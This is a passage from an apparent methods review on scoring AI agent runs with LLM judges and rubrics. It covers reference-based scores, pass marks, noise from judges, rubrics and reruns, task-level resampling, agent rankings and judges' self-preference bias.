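When no outcomes are available, an evaluator can give the scale a fixed point by comparing each piece of work with a reference. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) adopted this method in *QUEST* after two failed attempts to score research reports for training an agent. In the first, the judge saw one report at a time and marked each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of the scores were near 1, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspect the judge was too generous because it had nothing to compare the report with.

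They then had the judge decide whether each report was better than, equal to or worse than one by a stronger model. The agent lost almost every time early in training, so nearly all the scores were zero. In the final design, the judge sees both reports and grades each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program combines the grades into a total for each report and calculates

score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total)

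A score of 0.5 means the judge rated the report and the reference equally, and a report that earns 90% of the reference's total gets about 0.47.

This design also replaced three possible grades with a scale from 0 to 10, so the reference may not be the only reason the scores spread out. The earlier experiments with deliberately wrong reference answers showed that some judges hardly use the reference. When a judge does use it, the scores are easier to interpret as quality relative to a known piece of work, but they still aren't probabilities of success. A report can match its reference and still be wrong if the reference is wrong.

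### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark turns a graded score into a yes-or-no result. Every run at or above the mark counts as a success, so the evaluator makes two kinds of error, accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones. Raising the mark reduces the first kind and increases the second. Gerek and colleagues don't set a pass mark, but their data show what two possible marks would do:

| Accept patches that score | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
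|---|---|---|
| Above 0.513 | At most half | 7.8% |
| At least 0.836 | 17.9% | At most half |

The right mark depends on what the errors cost. If accepting a failed run costs F and rejecting a successful one costs R, accepting a run is worthwhile when its chance of success is above

F / (F + R)

Suppose the town in the well example would lose nine times as much by accusing the wrong factory as by having an expert redo a correct analysis. It should then accept a run only if the chance of success is above 90%. On the two biology benchmarks, even the top tenth of runs succeeded only 34% and 44% of the time. Accepting every run in scBench-Long's top tenth, where 44% succeeded, would make sense only if a false acceptance did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a false rejection. That might be true for a developer collecting promising analyses for an expert to review.

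This rule uses the chance of success, so the evaluator has to know the calibration curve for the runs in question. Published evaluations often choose a mark in other ways.

The strictest choice is to require full marks, the all-must-pass rule described earlier. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, reports both the average rubric score and a "perfect rate", the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion.

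Another approach is to define the pass mark by what the work achieved, as RECLAIM does with its score of 8 for a reproduced result. The pass mark then needs no separate justification, but the auditor still has to place each run in the right band.

Evaluators can also base the pass mark on human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this to convert graded results into passes and failures. The scores came from automatic checks, but the method would also work for a judge's rubric scores. For seven research-engineering tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. For many of the other software tasks, it was the target given to the human testers. Because each task has its own pass mark, a harsh scoring scale doesn't automatically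 produce more failures. A pass mark set at the human average is still demanding, because many of the experts' own attempts fall below it.

Xie and colleagues set minimum scores for the runs they would train on. Runs on tasks with checkable answers needed a perfect score, while research reports needed 0.475, or about 90% of the reference report's total. Accepting a bad run adds a flawed example to the training data, which is less serious than releasing a faulty agent to customers.

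Bodhwani and colleagues used a pass mark of 5 out of 7 and considered it strict enough if no more than 20% of accepted conversations had failed. The main set of conversations just met this limit, with the 20.0% failure rate given earlier. In the smaller sample that people also rated, where failures were more common, the same judge, using the same pass mark, accepted 63 conversations, of which 30 (48%) had failed.

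The right pass mark also depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 rated conversations about a point lower than the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, so Bodhwani and colleagues lowered its pass mark to 4 for the smaller sample. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) derives its pass or fail verdict from five ratings, each from 1 to 5. One of its five judges, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the others on all five ratings. If a company switched to that judge and kept its old pass mark, more runs would probably pass even if the agent hadn't improved.

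## How much of a difference between scores is noise?

A pass mark of 0.75 accepts a run that scores 0.75 and rejects one that scores 0.74. Whether a gap of that size means anything depends on how much the scores would move if the evaluator did everything again. Four parts of the process can turn out differently:

- **The judge call.** The same judge grades the same run on the same rubric again.
- **The judge model.** A different model does the grading.
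- **The rubric.** The rubric writer produces a new rubric for the same task.
- **The run.** The agent attempts the task again.

Which sources of variation count as noise depends on the claim. For a claim about one run, on one rubric, graded by one model, only variation between repeated judge calls is noise. A claim that agent A is better than agent B at a kind of work should also hold for other runs, other reasonable rubrics and other competent judges. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, deals with this problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, separates relative error, which changes the order of the scores, from absolute error, which also includes anything that moves all of them up or down together. A harsh judge causes absolute error, which matters for a pass mark but cancels when the same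 judge grades both agents.

### Asking the same judge again

On rubrics with narrow yes-or-no criteria, judges rarely change their verdicts. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a set of software tasks that includes questions about how a program works, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times each. The other figures come from studies described earlier:

| Study | What the judge graded repeatedly | Gradings | Verdicts that changed at least once |
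|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, SWE Atlas | 510 criteria on answers about code | 5 | 0.8% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, patches, rubrics by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 criteria | 5 | 2% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, patches, rubrics by Qwen3-32B | 100 criteria | 5 | 9% |
| Gerek and colleagues, patches | All criteria for 400 patches | 5 | 4.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, phone tasks | One verdict on each of 100 runs | 3 | 4% or 6%, depending on the judge |

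The difference between 2% and 9% suggests that a stronger model writes criteria that are easier to judge consistently. The evidence is borderline because each group has only 100 criteria, five from each of 20 tasks.

A single changed verdict can move the score a lot. On the well rubric, whose weights add up to 20, changing the verdict on a criterion with weight 2 moves the score by 0.10. Gerek and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.020 for a patch's score over five gradings, but 275 of the 400 patches got the same score every time, so the average for the other 125 was about 0.064.

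Middling scores were also less stable than high ones. Scores for agents' patches first graded between 0.8 and 1 had an average standard deviation of 0.012, compared with 0.034 for those first graded between 0.4 and 0.6. Patches in the middle probably meet more criteria only in part, and a judge could reasonably mark those criteria either way. As a rough guide, two equally good patches graded once each would usually differ by less than 0.03 near the top of the scale and by less than 0.09 in the middle.

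Judges are noisier when they give one overall grade. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small, older models grade answers to 29 questions 50 times. Chance accounted for about 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o-mini's. Both models are weaker judges than the ones in the table, so the format explains only part of the extra noise.

A judge that never changes its mind may still be a bad judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a pilot test on 20 responses produced identical scores both times, which gave a reliability of exactly 1. The paper points out that the figure would have been the same however poor the judge was. (Im's judge, which agreed with itself on 98.2% of runs and passed most of the failures, is an extreme case.)

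Perfect agreement can also result from a technical fault. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected about 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers and found that 99.8% of the repeated requests had initially returned a stored copy of the first reply. The service saved money by not calling the judge again, so the noise appeared to be zero. Anand caught the problem because each genuine reply has its own identifier.

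### Asking a different judge

On SpatialBench-Long, the tissue-biology benchmark, Diks and colleagues had four judges grade each run once. The judges' scores for the same run had an average standard deviation of 5.3 points out of 100. On scBench-Long, the single-cell benchmark, the average was 5.5 points. Both figures include the noise of single judge calls as well as consistent differences between the judge models.

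Most of the disagreement between judges is probably consistent rather than random. In SWE Atlas, repeated gradings by the same judge had an average kappa of 0.98, while three judges grading the same responses on 1,306 criteria had kappas of only 0.74 to 0.84. Repeating the grading with one judge therefore underestimates how much the score depends on the choice of judge.

Changing a judge's settings can have a similar effect to changing the model. Gerek and colleagues graded their 400 patches five times with the judge's reasoning turned off and five times with it set to medium. For 107 patches, the average score differed by more than 0.10 between the two settings. Medium reasoning used about ten times as many output tokens and made the scores less repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 instead of 0.020. These results don't show which setting is more accurate.

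Averaging several judges removes only the errors they don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the criteria where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and the raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. Whatever the cause, a small spread between judges doesn't show that their average is close to the human answer.

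### Writing the rubric again

Rewriting the rubric can change a score much more than rerunning the judge. Gerek and colleagues had the same model write three separate rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks. The rubrics averaged 10.4 to 10.5 criteria, but the criteria differed. When the judge graded the same patch on two of a task's rubrics, the scores differed by about 0.11 on average.

To isolate the effect of the rubric, five judge calls were averaged for each patch on each of the three rubrics. The three averages had a standard deviation of 0.081, four times the 0.020 for repeated calls on one rubric. Averaging more calls reduces only the variation between calls. With five calls, that falls from 0.020 to 0.009, but the variation between rubrics stays at 0.081, so the combined standard deviation only falls from about 0.083 to 0.081.

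Changing the rubric often changed the order of the patches on a task, so it didn't just raise or lower all their scores equally. Under any two of the three rubrics, the four sampled patches ranked in the same order on only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. With one fixed rubric, the order was the same in all five gradings on 63 tasks.

The three sets of rubrics separated passing patches from failing ones about equally well overall, with average within-task AUCs between 0.818 and 0.842 on the 77 tasks where some patches passed and others failed. But their scores for particular patches differed, so a decision that depends on one rubric for one task can be unreliable even when the average AUC is good.

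### Running the agent again

On SpatialBench-Long, the rubric scores of three attempts by the same agent at the same task had an average standard deviation of 8.7 points, well above the 5.3 between judges. On scBench-Long, the average standard deviation between attempts was 6.3 points, close to the 5.5 between judges. All four figures are probably somewhat low, because standard deviations calculated from only three or four values tend to underestimate the true spread, on average by about 11% for three values and 8% for four.

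Much of this variation can reflect real differences between attempts. The agent may notice the swapped labels on one attempt and miss them on the next, and a good judge should score those runs differently. The variation becomes noise when the evaluator uses one attempt to estimate how the agent usually performs. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex software passed 43.5% of its attempts, but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks.

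An agent's average score on a benchmark varies less between runs than its score on one task, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel. If the score on each task has a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs, the average of one run on each of 24 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each agent three times and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points in the agents' average scores on general tasks. The spread was larger on conversations with a simulated user. It also depended on the agent, from at most 0.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to at least 4.8 for Nemotron-3-Super.

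Sometimes a few collapsed runs cause most of the spread. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore separates how often a run makes a genuine attempt at the task from how much the scores vary among the runs that do. A developer whose agent scores 0.80, 0.82 and 0 has a different problem from one whose agent scores 0.35, 0.55 and 0.72, although both agents average 0.54.

### Putting the sources together

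For one agent on one task, with one judge and one rubric, the variance of the mean score is

variance = σ²(run) / R + σ²(call) / (R × C)

Here R is the number of runs, C is the number of judge calls per run, and each σ is the standard deviation from that source. Extra judge calls reduce only the second term, while extra runs reduce both. If the claim should also hold for other rubrics and judges, the formula needs two more terms:

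variance = σ²(rubric) / V + σ²(judge) / J + σ²(run) / R + σ²(call) / (V × J × R × C)

V is the number of rubric versions, J is the number of judge models, and C is now the number of calls for each combination of rubric version, judge and run. The formula assumes that the sources act independently, so it doesn't account for effects such as a judge being harsh on only one version of the rubric.

The table shows how much noise remains at different evaluation budgets. It combines run noise from SpatialBench-Long (0.087) with call noise (0.020) and rubric noise (0.081) from the coding study, and it uses a single judge. No benchmark has exactly this combination, but the pattern is typical when call noise is small.

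| Runs | Rubric versions | Calls per run and rubric | Judge calls in total | Standard deviation, rubrics fixed | Standard deviation, including rubric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.069 |

Calling the judge five times instead of once for each of three runs does almost nothing to reduce the noise. Adding three more runs reduces it a lot if the rubric is fixed. If the rubric isn't fixed, adding two more rubrics reduces the noise most.

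A benchmark average also depends on which tasks it includes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average over n tasks with T runs each as

variance = σ²(task) / n + σ²(run) / (n × T)

If the total number of runs is fixed, spreading them over more tasks lowers the standard error of the average score. More tasks reduce the error from differences between tasks, while the error from differences between runs of the same task depends only on the total number of runs. In one example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. With 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

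Adding tasks doesn't reduce an error that recurs on every task. A judge may consistently grade one system's answers higher than other judges do, and adding questions won't average that advantage out. Anand measured this with answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts). On MT-Bench, the chatbot test, real differences between systems could account for at most 79.8% of the variance in average scores from a single judge, even with unlimited questions. That figure assumes the judge is drawn from six current models. When the pool included three more judges, one of them deliberately weak, the limit fell to 60.0%.

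Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that the scores could reliably detect. It was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the question set, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. These limits come from the larger pool of judges, so they are probably too high for a panel of strong judges. They were also calculated for overall grades of chat answers, and nobody has measured them for rubric scores on long agent runs.

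### Noise in the outcome

The outcome is noisy too, even when the outcome grader makes no mistakes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, compares the final database with the expected one, so the same conversation always gets the same verdict. But an agent that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, and this randomness limits how well anything can predict a single outcome.

Imagine that an agent has a true pass rate of 2% on half of its tasks and 20% on the other half. A perfect predictor gives the exact rate, p, for every task. The outcome Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and its average at any given p is p, so the covariance of p and Y equals the variance of p. The correlation is therefore

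r = Var(p) / (SD(p) × SD(Y)) = SD(p) / SD(Y)

The average pass rate is 11%, and both rates are 9 points away from it, so SD(p) is 0.09. SD(Y) is √(0.11 × 0.89), or about 0.313. The correlation is therefore 0.09/0.313, or about 0.29, even though the predictor is each task's true pass rate.

Averaging several runs per task makes the outcome less noisy and raises the ceiling:

| Runs per task | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor of the pass rate |
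|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

The ceiling applies to predictions of how often an agent passes a task. A judge gives a rubric score after reading a particular run, so the score can in principle reflect whether that run succeeded and exceed the ceiling. An agent's average rubric score on a task, or a forecast made before the run, usually can't.

Real ceilings are often higher than in this example. The ceiling for single outcomes is the square root of the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences in pass rate. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found intraclass correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, which correspond to ceilings from 0.55 to 0.88.

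The counts that Diks and colleagues published allow the same calculation for SpatialBench-Long. The 792 runs form 264 groups of three attempts by one model at one task:

| Passes in the group | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 237 |
| 1 of 3 | 14 |
| 2 of 3 | 6 |
| 3 of 3 | 7 |

These counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.55, which limits the correlation between rubric scores and passing to about 0.74. The actual correlation was 0.24, so luck in the outcomes can't be the main reason it was low.

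### What three replicates reveal

Three runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's pass rate on one task. The 95% interval for the true rate is 0% to 56% if no run passes and 6% to 79% if one does. In the example where the agent's pass rate is 2% on harder tasks and 20% on easier ones, it would fail all three runs on 94% of the harder tasks and 51% of the easier ones. More than a third of the tasks with three failures would be easier ones.

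The SpatialBench-Long study reports a correlation of 0.36 between rubric scores and a "replicate pass rate". As an earlier section explained, this pass rate probably includes partial credit, because too many runs have a value above zero. The table above strengthens that conclusion, because only 27 groups contain a pass. At most 81 runs can therefore have a true pass rate above zero, but Diks and colleagues count 275. In their methods, they also mention scores for separate components of an answer, which could account for the additional runs.

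### Why runs on the same task count for less

Three runs on one task carry less information than three runs on different tasks, because an agent's results on the same task are correlated. On SpatialBench-Long, 5.9% of all runs passed, but when an agent had passed a task once, its other runs on that task passed 57% of the time. On scBench-Long, the figures were 11.7% and about 48%.

An interval that treats every run as independent will be too narrow for a claim about tasks in general. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had the highest pass rate on scBench-Long, with 16 passes in 63 runs (25.4%). Diks and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 16% to 37% from the 63 runs. The model passed all three runs on two tasks, two runs on four tasks, one run on two tasks and none on the other 13. Treating the 21 tasks as the independent units gives an interval of roughly 10%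 to 41%.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula for the standard error of accuracy that divides by the total number of runs, which conflicts with their own formula for tasks and trials. The more often each task is repeated, the more this understates the uncertainty about tasks in general. GPT-5 made 64 attempts at each of GAIA's 26 hardest questions, and 44.2% of those attempts were correct. Dividing by all 1,664 runs gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation between attempts at the same question (an intraclass correlation of 0.629) gives about 7.8. The smaller figure would be adequate for a claim about those 26 questions, but not for one about hard questions in general.

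Resampling by task avoids the problem without any assumptions about the size of the correlation. For a benchmark with 24 tasks, the evaluator:

1. draws 24 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all
2. keeps every run on each drawn task, counting them again each time the task appears
3. recalculates the result, such as the AUC or an average score
4. repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval

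To compare two agents, the evaluator calculates the difference between their scores in each draw of tasks. Both agents then face the same tasks, so a draw with many easy tasks raises both scores.

Whether the unit of analysis is the task or the run can change how convincing a result looks. Diks and colleagues resampled by task for the correlation of 0.36 and got an interval from 0.07 to 0.57. If the 692 runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 0.29 to 0.42. The wider interval is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one.

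Tasks may not be independent. Eleven of the 24 SpatialBench-Long tasks come from the same research on pancreatic cancer, so an agent that misreads one of its datasets may fail several of them. Resampling whole bodies of research would account for this, but the tasks come from only four, which is too few for a reliable confidence interval.

Agents can also share an underlying model, so their results may not be independent. Most of the 25 agents in the customer-service study came from models tested at two settings, so Bodhwani and colleagues resampled by model. Their judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of close pairs, with an interval of 12% to 50%.

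### What to report

Anand examined 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A reader of the others can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run. For a rubric score, the following details make the noise visible:

- **Replicates:** the number of runs per task, the spread between them, and how crashed or unfinished runs counted
- **Judge calls:** the judge's exact model and settings, the number of calls per run, and whether repeated calls returned fresh replies
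- **Rubric versions:** who or what wrote the rubric, whether all agents faced the same version, and how much scores changed with a new one
- **Intervals:** the 95% interval, and whether the resampling was by run, task or something larger

An evaluator can roughly estimate each source of noise without repeating everything on the whole benchmark, by grading a few dozen runs five times and writing three rubrics for each of perhaps ten tasks. The rest of the budget can then go to the largest source. Publishing the score and outcome of every run also lets other people calculate the intervals themselves.

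A result from an invented 40-task benchmark might read: "Agent A scored 0.06 higher than agent B (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11, from resampling tasks). Each agent made three runs per task. One judge graded each run once, on one rubric per task. On ten tasks with three rubrics each, A's lead ranged from 0.02 to 0.09."

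## Do rubric scores rank agents fairly?

Evaluators usually compare agents by their average scores over many runs. A judge that is often wrong about single runs can still rank agents correctly if its mistakes are random and the agents differ enough in quality. Averaging doesn't help if the judge consistently gives one agent more credit than another for equally good work.

### Why averages do better than single scores

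An agent's expected average score depends on its success rate, p, and on how the judge scores its passes and failures:

average score = p × (average score of passes) + (1 − p) × (average score of failures)

Suppose that passes average 0.70 and failures average 0.50, whichever agent produced them. Each extra 10 points of success then adds 0.02 to an agent's average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23, the AUC is about 0.73, the same as for the supervisor judge in GAUGE, the customer-service study. This is how often the less successful of two agents would get the higher average:

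| Success rates | 1 run each | 150 runs each | 1,500 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 41% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 80% and 70% | 48% | 24% | 1% |
| 80% and 75% | 49% | 36% | 13% |

With 150 runs each, the judge almost never ranks the first pair in the wrong order, but it does so for the last pair more than a third of the time.

Now suppose the judge gives higher scores for the way the agent with the 75% success rate works, so that its failures average 0.55. Its expected average score becomes 0.6625, while the agent with the 80% success rate averages 0.66. The less successful agent ranks higher, and more runs would only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

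### Agents that are far apart

The 25 agents in GAUGE had success rates from 28% to 87%. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked them in almost the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Bodhwani and colleagues got correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 from all four judges they tried, and 0.93 when a different model played the customer.

Labels that agree poorly with people's can still produce a good ranking. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) compared ways of labeling search results as relevant or irrelevant. One crude baseline kept an initial 256 human labels and assumed that every other document was irrelevant. Its labels agreed with people's less often than chance would predict, but on two measures its ranking of the search systems had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

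As a stricter check, Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems in their coding study by the average rubric score of each system's failing patches alone. They left out passing patches because those score higher, so a system's average over all its patches mostly reflects how often it passes. Although all of the remaining patches failed the tests, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by success rate.

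Stronger systems fail on a harder set of tasks, which could distort the comparison. The correlation was 0.950 when Gerek and colleagues compared failing patches only within the same task, and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed. The systems' success rates ranged from 25% to 79%, so the result is weak evidence about two systems a few points apart.

### Agents that are nearly equal

Developers often have to choose between versions of an agent with similar success rates. In GAUGE, 87 pairs of agents had measured success rates less than 0.1 apart, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of them (31%). It made this error in under 1% of the 211 pairs that were further apart. When Bodhwani and colleagues counted only pairs less than 0.05 apart, the error rate rose to 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. None of the four judges produced a statistically significant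 ranking of the eleven most successful agents.

Scattered errors alone could produce a rate like 31%, as the invented example suggests. The measured success rates are also uncertain. Most have a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.06. In many close pairs, the agent with the lower measured rate may actually be better.

But part of the error favored OpenAI agents. GPT-5.5 ranked third by outcomes and the two versions of GPT-5.4 ranked seventh and ninth, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked these three agents first, second and third. Based on the published ranks, Claude reversed 18 of the 55 pairs among the top eleven agents, and 13 of those reversals placed an OpenAI agent above a more successful one from another company.

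### Would more judges help?

Averaging all four judges' ratings left the error on close pairs unchanged at 27 of 87. Bodhwani and colleagues explain that the judges reversed the same pairs, so their errors could not cancel. GPT-5.5, for example, also ranked the three OpenAI agents first, second and third.

Their other counts show only partial overlap. They compared five sets of ratings, including those from the judge in the customer's role. Of the close pairs, 60 were reversed by at least one set, 22 by just one, and only four by all five. Each set reversed about 29 pairs, and two sets had roughly 17 reversals in common on average, compared with about 10 if their errors had been independent. The judges also read the same conversations, so an unrepresentative sample could mislead them all. Adding conversations, rather than judges, would reduce that problem.

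Choosing a good judge can matter more than adding judges or verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 head-to-head chatbot comparisons on which people had already voted. They measured how well each judge's ranking of nine chatbots matched the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship:

| Judge | Kendall's tau |
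|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 |

The majority vote did worse than the two best judges. Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to identify the chatbot people preferred in the 23 pairs with a clear favorite. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair in 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna couldn't reliably identify the favorite in 16 of them, even with up to 100 verdicts, which may be because it ran with reasoning turned off. People's votes record what they liked, so the study shows how much the choice of judge can change a ranking, but not which judge best recognizes successful work.

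Agreement among judges doesn't show that their ranking is right. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, five judges ranked 17 models in broadly the same order, and all five put GPT-5.4 first. They also all ranked Qwen3.5-9B above Ministral-8B, but a rule-based check reversed those two. The check covers little more than whether the agent called the required tools and finished the conversation. Without human labels or a full outcome check, we can't tell which order is right.

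The same study shows why one judge should grade every agent in a comparison. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. A table that took GPT-5.4's result from the first judge and Gemini 3 Flash's from the second would show Gemini ahead, 49.0% to 33.8%, although both judges ranked GPT-5.4 higher.

### Differences that outcomes don't explain

Diks and colleagues compared agents' rubric scores on SpatialBench-Long, the tissue-biology benchmark, after adjusting each run's score for the task, whether the run passed and how much of the answer it got right. Some models still scored far from the level these adjustments predicted, ranging from 26.8 points below to 11.6 points above on a 100-point scale.

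Gemini 3.5 Flash stands out because it did well on outcomes and poorly on the rubric. These are its results and those of two OpenAI models, all running in the same software:

| Model | Runs passed, of 72 | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | About 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | About 63% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's four extra passes on the tissue tasks could be luck, but it also passed more runs on scBench-Long, the single-cell benchmark, where it passed 14 of 63 and GPT-5.4 passed 6. Across both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 22 of 135 runs and GPT-5.4 passed 10. GPT-5.4 had the higher rubric score on the tissue tasks, so choosing between them by that score would have meant picking the model that reached the right answer less often.

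All four judges ranked the models in broadly the same order. Two were Claude models from Anthropic and two were GPT models from OpenAI, and the runs with the highest average scores also came from those companies' models. The judges' agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared preference. Adding a judge from Google or another company would have been useful.

The judges didn't simply give longer runs higher scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 61 turns per run, more than any other model in that software, but scored below the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

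### Do judges favor their own family?

Bodhwani and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale. The figure comes from comparing its ratings with GPT-5.5's:

(Opus's rating − GPT-5.5's rating, for Claude agents) − (Opus's rating − GPT-5.5's rating, for other agents) = 0.75

This removes any constant difference in harshness between the judges, but it can't show which judge is biased. If GPT-5.5 underrated Claude agents and Opus rated everyone fairly, the result would also be positive.

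The rankings suggest that GPT-5.5 contributed to the gap. The four versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by outcomes, but GPT-5.5 ranked them between eighth and eleventh. It ranked a version of Qwen3-235B with a 59% success rate above a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with an 87% rate. The Opus judge also ranked the four Claude agents lower than they ranked by outcomes, between fourth and eighth, so it didn't favor them in the ordinary sense of ranking them too high.

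The figure could also be positive because one judge spread its ratings more widely than the other. Claude agents succeeded in about 78% of conversations on average, compared with about 51% for the other agents. If Opus separated good agents from poor ones by more points than GPT-5.5 did, it would seem to favor the Claude agents just because they were better.

Criteria that a program can check give clearer evidence, because they show exactly when a judge is wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had twelve models judge one another's work and calculated

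self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on own work / false-pass rate on unrelated models' work

The false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. When the criteria were software tests, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so a few mistakes can produce a large ratio. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

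A judge can produce this result without recognizing or preferring its own work, because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program may misunderstand it the same way while judging the program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found such shared mistakes when a judge's own answers served as the answer key. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They underestimated stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Errors like these narrow the gaps between agents' scores and can reverse the order of agents that are close in ability.

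The size of self-preference varies a lot between studies. On HealthBench, a set of medical chats, the self-preference study found that it could shift a model's score by up to 10 points relative to a panel's majority vote. Using panels of judges reduced self-preference in that study but did not remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. When eight judges ranked answers without a rubric, seven still favored their own, so the rubric's wording can't be the only cause.

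*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign that two models favored their own answers when they graded with a fixed rubric. The judge 5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The study tested only one model from each family, so it can't rule out this bias in other models.

The company that made a judge also doesn't reliably predict which agents the judge will favor. Han and Kim compared each judge's verdicts with the human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored chatbots from their own companies, but Claude Haiku 4.5 marked down Anthropic's chatbots, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favored them. Using a judge from a company with no agents in the ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking is fair.

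### A preferred style or real progress?

When one agent's failed attempts score higher than another's, the judge may be rewarding a way of working, such as explaining carefully or following steps in a familiar order. Or the higher-scoring agent may be getting closer to success, which a pass/fail label doesn't show.

This question matters more for strong coding systems, whose failing patches score almost as high as their passing ones. The gap between passing and failing scores is 0.480 for the weakest system and 0.062 for the strongest. If the success rate rose by five percentage points, the average score would rise by 0.024 with the weakest system's gap but only 0.003 with the strongest's. A small difference in how the judge scores two strong agents' work can easily outweigh an increase of 0.003.

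Some of the higher scores reflect real progress. Failing patches averaged 0.719 if they passed some of the tests the fix had to satisfy, and 0.474 if they passed none. Stronger systems produced more of the first kind, as an earlier section described.

But near misses don't explain the whole pattern. Gerek and colleagues also looked at only the 2,999 patches that passed none of those tests, and the systems' average scores on these patches again correlated with their success rates, at 0.968. A patch can fail every test and still fix most of the problem, for example if one error stops the program from starting. A judge could also give higher scores to a strong system's cleaner code, whether or not it is closer to working. The tests can't separate these explanations because all of these patches get the same result.

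The biology results also fit both explanations. Diks and colleagues reviewed 75 runs by hand and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision, after doing much of the analysis. Gemini models more often grouped the data wrongly or made mistakes in processing it. This is evidence that real progress explains some of the difference in scores, but the sample can't be used to estimate how much, because the reviewers chose the runs partly for their unusual scores. Diks and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3.5 Flash's low score may reflect a weakness in the rubrics or answer keys.

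Four kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

| Check | If the judge prefers a style | If the progress is real |
|---|---|---|
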